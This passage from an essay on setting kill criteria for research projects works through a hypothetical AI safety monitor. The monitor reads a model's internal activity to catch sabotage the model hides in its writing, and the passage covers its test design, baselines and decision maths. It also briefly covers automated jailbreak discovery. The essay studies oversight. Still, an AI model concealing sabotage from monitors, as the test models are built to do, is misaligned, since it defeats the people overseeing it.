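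*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals by AI agents with the papers that people went on to publish, and found that the agents were better at finding directions than at turning them into concrete approaches. This comparison measures agreement with human researchers, who can share the same mistakes. For example, an agent that had proposed going back to single neurons in 2024 would probably have scored badly.

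Cheap agents could let alignment teams count false kills, which drug companies can seldom afford to do. In the earlier example, finding one good drug among the rejects took 65 years of work. An alignment team could give agents a hundred methods known to work, mixed with others not known to work, and count how many of the good ones the agents reject. Fable 5.1's attempt at SDPO was accidentally one such trial.

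## How an alignment team could commit to kill conditions in advance

DeepMind's interpretability team never set a score at which it would stop its work on sparse autoencoders. A hypothetical example shows what a full commitment might look like. In January 2027, a team of three at an AI company is building a monitor that reads a model's internal activity to catch misbehaviour the model conceals in its writing. Their prototype translates the activity into text, and a second model searches that text for bad intentions. The prototype has worked in a few demonstrations, and the team wants $1 million to build a version that monitors all of the company's AI agents.

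### The commitment on one page

Before anyone approves the money, the team and its managers sign this page.

| Item | What they agree |
|---|---|
| **Claim** | The monitor catches concealed sabotage that simpler monitors miss, including kinds it has never seen. |
| **Cheapest test that could refute it** | Another team trains models to sabotage their work in three ways that the monitor's builders don't know about. It records 200 runs with sabotage and 1,000 honest runs. |
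| **Baselines** | A language model that reads everything the agent wrote and did, and a linear probe on the agent's internal activity. |
| **Threshold** | The monitor catches at least 10 percentage points more of the sabotage than the better baseline, when each may flag 1% of the honest runs. |
| **Date and budget** | 19 February 2027, after six weeks and $100,000. |
| **Who decides** | Two researchers from other teams and one from outside the company rule on whether the monitor met the threshold. If it didn't, the head of safety research ends the project. |
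| **When the test doesn't count** | Fewer than 150 of the 200 runs contain real sabotage, or the recordings are faulty. The team may then repeat the test once. |
| **Excuses ruled out** | "The sabotage was unrealistic." "The monitor needs more training data." "It will work on the next model." |
| **What would reopen the work** | Someone else's monitor of this kind beats both baselines on unfamiliar sabotage, or the text-reading baseline catches less than half as much on a new model as it does now. |

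The threshold is the hardest item to choose. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Concept and application of the probability of pharmacological success (PoPS)*, describe how the drug company GSK chooses one. They argue that a team has to define "good" before it can decide whether a drug is good enough. For one brain drug, GSK required that at least 80% of patients get the right level of effect and that fewer than 5% get too much. Its scientists didn't know exactly how strong the effect had to be, so they ran simulations across the whole plausible range instead of picking one number. An alignment team that is unsure how good its monitor has to be could do the same.

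The threshold should also allow for chance. Suppose the company would gladly use a monitor with a true advantage of 15 points. If the monitor and the baseline disagree on a third of the 200 sabotage runs, chance typically moves the measured advantage by about 4 points. With a threshold of 15, the team would reject the monitor half the time, which is the mistake Eisai nearly made with lecanemab. Lowering the threshold to 10 would reduce that to about one time in ten, and a monitor with no advantage would still pass less than one time in 100.

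The rule about when the test doesn't count separates an idea that failed from one that wasn't properly tested, as Pfizer's three conditions do for drugs. The judges have to apply it before they see the scores, because otherwise the team will look for faulty recordings only when the scores are bad.

Any of the three excuses could be true. The invented sabotage may well be unrealistic, for example, but the team should object to the general design in January, while that could still improve the test. A team that believes its monitor needs a better model should wait for one before asking for $1 million.

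### What the test is worth

Suppose the team thinks its idea has a 20% chance of being sound, meaning that the full version would catch real concealed misbehaviour. Suppose also that the monitor would pass the test 80% of the time if the idea is sound and 20% of the time if it isn't. These error rates are much higher than luck alone would produce, because a model trained to sabotage its work may differ from one with its own reasons for hiding something, and recording more runs wouldn't fix that.

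Out of 100 teams in this position, the results would be:

| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| 20 sound ideas | 16 | 4 |
| 80 unsound ideas | 16 | 64 |

Half of the ideas that pass are sound, so passing raises the chance that an idea is sound from 20% to 50%. Only 4 of the 68 that fail are sound, so failing lowers that chance to about 6%.

Counting in units of $100,000, the test costs 1 and the full version costs 10. Suppose a monitor that works would be worth 40. If the team builds the full version without a test, it can expect 20% of 40, or 8, for a cost of 10, which is a loss of 2. If it tests first and builds only after a pass, the expected gain is

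0.32 × (0.5 × 40 − 10) − 1 = 2.2.

The test is therefore worth 4.2 more than going ahead without it, and 2.2 more than giving up now. After a fail, the continuation rule requires stopping, because a 6% chance of 40 is worth 2.4 and the full version still costs 10.

The 20% is a guess, since alignment has no base rates, but the team can calculate how far off it could be without changing the plan. With these costs and error rates, testing is the best choice if the chance is between about 12% and 50%. Below that range the team should give up without a test, and above it the team should go ahead without one.

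The plan also depends on how often the test rejects sound ideas. With the numbers above, it wrongly kills four sound ideas for every 64 unsound ones it correctly kills. If sound ideas passed only 43% of the time instead of 80%, the plan would be no better than giving up at the start.

### Doing the most informative step first

The full project has three steps, and all of them have to succeed. People tend to begin with the step they already know how to do, which for this team would be the engineering needed to record every agent's internal activity without slowing the agents down.

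| Step | Time | Chance of success | Chance of failure per week of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record every agent's activity | 12 weeks | 90% | 0.8% |
| Pass the test on unfamiliar sabotage | 6 weeks | 32% | 11.3% |
| Cut false alarms until people can review them all | 9 weeks | 55% | 5% |

The better rule is to start with the step that yields the most information per unit of time. If a team learns only at the end of a step whether it has failed, it can rank the steps by dividing each one's chance of failure by its length, as in the last column. The team would work for an average of 23 weeks before failing or finishing if it started with the easiest step and left the test until last, but only 11 weeks if it started with the test, then the false alarms, then the recording. The chance of success is the same in either order, but the team that tests first spends much less time on projects that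 fail.

If a step can fail at any moment, −ln(*p*)/*t* is a slightly better score, where *p* is the step's chance of success and *t* is the time it takes. Both scores give the same order here. One machine-learning researcher had made little progress for over a year before adopting this approach, and then finished a project every four months on average, though other changes helped too.

By the same reasoning, the team could run a shorter test before the six-week one. It could spend a few days training its monitor on the same kind of sabotage the monitor will have to detect. A good score would prove very little, because this training gives the monitor an unfair advantage. But if the monitor can't find the sabotage even with that help, it is unlikely to find kinds it has never seen. Researchers call such a result a ceiling, because it shows roughly how well a method could do under the best conditions.

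A failed experiment usually rules out one version of an idea, and a broad idea may have hundreds. So the team also needs to ask why the monitor failed. If the translated text contains no trace of the sabotage, other versions that rely on the same translation will probably fail too. If the trace is there and the second model missed it, the result counts against the second model. The project still ends in both cases under the conditions on the page, but recording the reason would help someone decide later whether to reopen it.

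### Public commitments in AI safety

In 2019 an AI safety researcher publicly listed evidence that would make further AI safety work look like a poor use of time. The list included a convincing plan for aligning even superintelligent AI, signs that others would do enough of the work anyway, AI systems that were better at the work than people, and some other technology transforming the world first. Two conditions were quite specific. The researcher would stop if Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Nate Soares and Dario Amodei all thought alignment was solved, and would probably be doing something else if the chance of human-level AI within 50 years were below 30%.

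These are conditions for stopping a career rather than a project. They would be met if the problem were solved, distant or better handled by others. None of them covers a research method that isn't working, so someone could spend ten years on a failing method without meeting any of them.

Companies have begun to publish dated goals. In February 2026, Anthropic introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap (Anthropic, 2026), hoping that public dates would act as a "forcing function" and get its departments to work together. The company says it will try not to weaken goals merely because it can't achieve them. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) archives the goals the company has since finished, changed or dropped, with their old wording.

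| Goal | Original date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three unconventional security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two under way by 2 April |
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished 29 March |
| List what a highly secure, isolated research network would need | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then finished |
| Publish policy proposals | 1 July 2026 | Finished by 8 July |
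| Check systematically that Claude's training and behaviour follow its constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly done; retired 19 October |
| Find jailbreaks at least as well as paid outsiders do | 1 January 2027 | Finished 6 October 2026 |

The jailbreak goal includes nearly every item on the monitor team's page. Its baseline was the combined work of everyone in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find ways around the company's safeguards. Anthropic compared its automated system with the best human entry on each of 8 questions, under 3 versions of its safeguards. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks or months. But Anthropic hadn't said whether it would set a new date, try another method or give up if the system lost.

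The same is true of most of the roadmap. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis by GovAI, Anthropic says that falling short would "reflect poorly" on the company. That encourages the company to work hard on a goal, but also discourages it from abandoning one that has turned out to be a bad idea. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi calls the policy behind the roadmap "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

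One of Anthropic's goals comes close to a stopping condition. The company said that after listing what an isolated network would need, it would decide on next steps within two weeks and might give the project a lower priority. It didn't say what cost or loss of productivity would lead it to do so. By May it had become sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within a year or two and had moved the people to more urgent security work, though it still planned to finish the list. In October it reported that it had built prototypes, was putting the necessary controls into production and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. Ending the project because of the doubts in May might therefore have been a false kill. However, Anthropic is judging its own work, and it left out the physical security that the original goal included.

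A team can stop something because of evidence without having set a criterion, as Anthropic did under its alignment goal. It had promised to check a sample of its training data for conflicts with Claude's constitution, but stopped doing so routinely after the check found nothing that existing reviews hadn't already caught. That may have been sensible, but a check can also find nothing new because it doesn't work. Anthropic could have tested this by planting a few conflicts in the data and agreeing in advance to drop the check if existing reviews caught them all.

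### Milestones set by public funders

Public funders can stop paying for a project they don't run, so one might expect them to use kill criteria more often. In June 2025 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) offered £18 million to one organisation to develop AI that could produce mathematical guarantees of safety. In its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), ARIA asked applicants to choose measures of progress, find out how well off-the-shelf tools already scored on them, and predict how their own work and general AI progress would change the scores over two years. It encouraged them to list many research directions, "knowing that you will want to drop most of them".

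ARIA then cancelled the award. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), programme director David Dalrymple explains that the last four or five leading models had all been more capable than expected, and that general-purpose AI would probably soon have many of the abilities the £18 million was meant to produce. Close to the application deadline, Dalrymple told two colleagues that ARIA would more likely than not fund none of the applicants. One of them asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple agreed, and so did the chief executive.

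ARIA quickly decided against its own plan, which is unusual for a sponsor. But Dalrymple mentions no criterion that ARIA had set beforehand, and says that stopping so late hadn't seemed possible until the colleague suggested it. ARIA could have written a criterion in June from its own questions to applicants. For example, it could have said it would cancel the award if off-the-shelf models were on course to reach the programme's targets without it. Applicants would then have known the risk before they wrote up to 50 pages and looked for £3.6 million in outside funding.

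ARIA uses milestones for the projects it funds, which applicants propose and the agency's staff help to finalise. Under a UK government policy paper, programme managers can change both objectives and milestones. This lets them keep a good project going after it misses a target, but a missed milestone doesn't by itself end a project.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) went further with a programme it launched in 2011 to help universities and small companies develop drugs for the nervous system. Cywin and Tamiz (2017), in *National Institutes of Health Blueprint Neurotherapeutics Network*, report that staff met each team about every two weeks and formally decided once or twice a year whether to keep funding it. Before the programme started, the NIH expected to lose half of the projects at each stage. Of the first 15, six missed their initial milestones and were stopped. Most of these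 failed a very cheap test. Either the compound no longer worked when chemists made it again, or small changes to the molecule didn't improve it in any predictable way.

Of the nine that went on, two missed the next year's milestones, one ran out of time and one withdrew for business reasons. The other five either left the programme successfully or were still advancing in 2017. Both authors worked for the NIH, but their account includes possible false kills. They write that some of the stopped projects "still had promise", but the programme couldn't afford to start them again with new compounds. A project on hearing loss carried on with a different NIH grant, fixed its problems and became a company. The decision to stop paying bound only the programme, so the researchers could look for money elsewhere.

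Among these examples, only the NIH programme attached a consequence to a missed research milestone and applied it repeatedly. The researcher's 2019 list has consequences but no research milestones. Anthropic and ARIA have dates and baselines but don't state what result would make them stop.

### When people game or move the threshold

A written threshold gives a team a target, which it can sometimes reach without a sound idea. Suppose the monitor team may submit up to three versions of its monitor, stopping when one passes. If each version of an unsound idea has an independent 20% chance of passing, there is a 49% chance that one will pass. The chance that a passing idea is sound would then fall from 50% to 34%, and the extra tests and bad projects would cancel the whole gain of 2.2. AI agents can produce versions far faster than people, so a team that uses them needs a strict limit on submissions.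 The page addresses this by keeping the sabotage secret and allowing a repeat only if the test itself was faulty.

People can also move the threshold. In the change log of its Responsible Scaling Policy (its rules for handling dangerous AI abilities), Anthropic (2026) reports that in 2024 it finished a set of safety tests three days after a three-month limit. It then extended the limit to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. That may be a good reason, since a hurried test can miss a dangerous ability, but the company changed the limit after missing it.

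Anthropic at least made the change in public, where others could object. A team may have to change a threshold, since it could learn in the second week that the test makes no sense. But it can promise to record every change with a reason, get the judges to agree to it, and make no changes after anyone has seen a result.

Outside judges reduce the temptation to read a result generously. But they may also end a good project on a hunch, as Pfizer's leaders seem to have done with GLP-1. The page therefore limits the judges to ruling on whether the test was valid and whether the monitor beat the better baseline by 10 points. They cannot stop the project just because they find the idea unpromising.

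### Ideas that need more time

Some good ideas would fail any six-week test. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects, and its reviewers urged him to drop the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all of his effort into it anyway (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009, *Incentives and Creativity*). After four years he had good evidence that the method worked, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for it. By his account, the NIH would have cut off his funding if he hadn't had results when the grant ended. People remember this case, like GLP-1, because the idea succeeded.

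Retesting every failed idea would lose more than it gained. In the example, 68 of 100 ideas fail, and four of those are sound. Retesting all 68 would cost 68 and find about three of the four, worth 96 after the cost of building them. About 13 unsound ideas would also pass, wasting 128. Overall, the teams would lose about 100.

Reopening a project makes more sense when new evidence appears. A failed idea has a 6% chance of being sound, and another test becomes worthwhile at about 12%, so the new evidence must be roughly twice as likely to appear if the idea is sound as if it isn't. Another group's success with a similar monitor would easily be enough, but a more capable model with no other change might not be. The team should also keep its code, data and notes usable by others.

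If an idea can't produce a meaningful result in six weeks, the team shouldn't invent a test just to have one. It could instead name an intermediate result that a sound idea should produce within a year, or set a spending limit. Reaching the limit would end the funding without implying that the idea was wrong. A manager could then decide how many such projects to support at once. DeepMind's two-week limit for open-ended work would be too short for most of them.

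### Whether the threat of stopping makes people timid

The most serious objection to kill conditions is that if researchers can lose their jobs over a failed test, they may avoid ideas that are likely to fail, including the ones most worth trying.

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models this with someone who works for two periods and can use a known method, try a new one or do nothing. Suppose the known method succeeds half the time. The new one has a 40% chance at first, but if it works once, its chance of working again is 90%. Someone who tries the new method and goes back to the old one after a failure can expect 1.06 successes over the two periods, compared with 1.00 from the old method alone. But the new method is more likely to fail in the first period, so an employer who punishes early failure pushes people towards the old one.

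Manso concludes that the best way to encourage new ideas is to tolerate early failure, reward later success, and give people job security and prompt feedback. In the model, the threat of dismissal can discourage exploration, but it also stops people from doing nothing, so its overall effect can go either way.

In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso (2013) tested the idea on 379 people in a laboratory. Each participant ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 rounds, starting with advice from a previous manager whose strategy was decent but not the best. To find the best strategy, participants had to move the stand to another location and change the recipe, which usually lowered profits for a while.

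| How participants earned money | Ended at the best location |
|---|---|
| Half of the profits from all 20 rounds | 40% |
| A fixed wage | 60% |
| Half of the profits from the last 10 rounds | 80% |
| The same, but the session ended after 10 rounds if profits were too low | 45% |
| The same threat, with a payment if the session ended early | 65% |

Adding the threat cut the share who found the best location from 80% to 45%, and the payment reversed more than half of that drop. The payment was a modest 250 francs, the experiment's currency, while a good stand could earn its owner about 700 in the last ten rounds. A larger payment might have helped more.

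The results for the two groups under threat leave out people whose sessions ended early. When Ederer and Manso include them, the threat still clearly does harm, but the benefit of the payment is small enough that it could be due to chance. They also set the profit target so that people could reach it by following the old manager's advice. A kill criterion that low-risk work could easily pass would have the same fault. The monitor team's threshold is better here because a small improvement to an existing monitor wouldn't beat the original by 10 points.

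Azoulay and colleagues looked for the same effect among working scientists. They followed 73 biologists appointed between 1993 and 1995 by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private charity that funds people instead of projects. HHMI's initial funding typically lasts five years, and its first review is fairly lenient. The comparison group came from 393 winners of early-career prizes, who relied mainly on NIH grants. These grants usually last three to five years, pay for a defined project and are harder to renew after a failure.

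After their appointment, the HHMI scientists published 39% more papers than similar prize winners and 96% more papers that were among the most cited 1%. They also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before, which suggests that they were taking bigger risks and weren't simply better scientists.

HHMI didn't choose its scientists at random, though, and it gave them generous budgets and prestige as well as time. Azoulay and colleagues matched the two groups on past publications, funding and other characteristics, but couldn't match them on everything HHMI's judges saw. The comparison also can't show how much of the difference came from tolerance of failure.

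This is compatible with ending projects. HHMI's scientists could drop an unpromising line of work at any time and move the money to another, whereas the NIH had paid for a particular plan. HHMI protected the scientist's position rather than the project. Even when it decided not to renew someone, it kept funding them for two more years so that their laboratory didn't have to close.

The monitor team's company could do something similar by promising, before the test begins, that all three researchers will keep their jobs and pay for at least a year whatever the result. It could also let them choose their next project in advance and count a clear negative result in their favour at the next promotion. The promise costs little if the company has other work for them, as Chorus did for its staff. A small organisation with a single project can't credibly make this promise, because it may not survive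 the project's failure. Its funder would have to make the promise instead, by setting aside several months of salaries that the team receives only if it stops the project.
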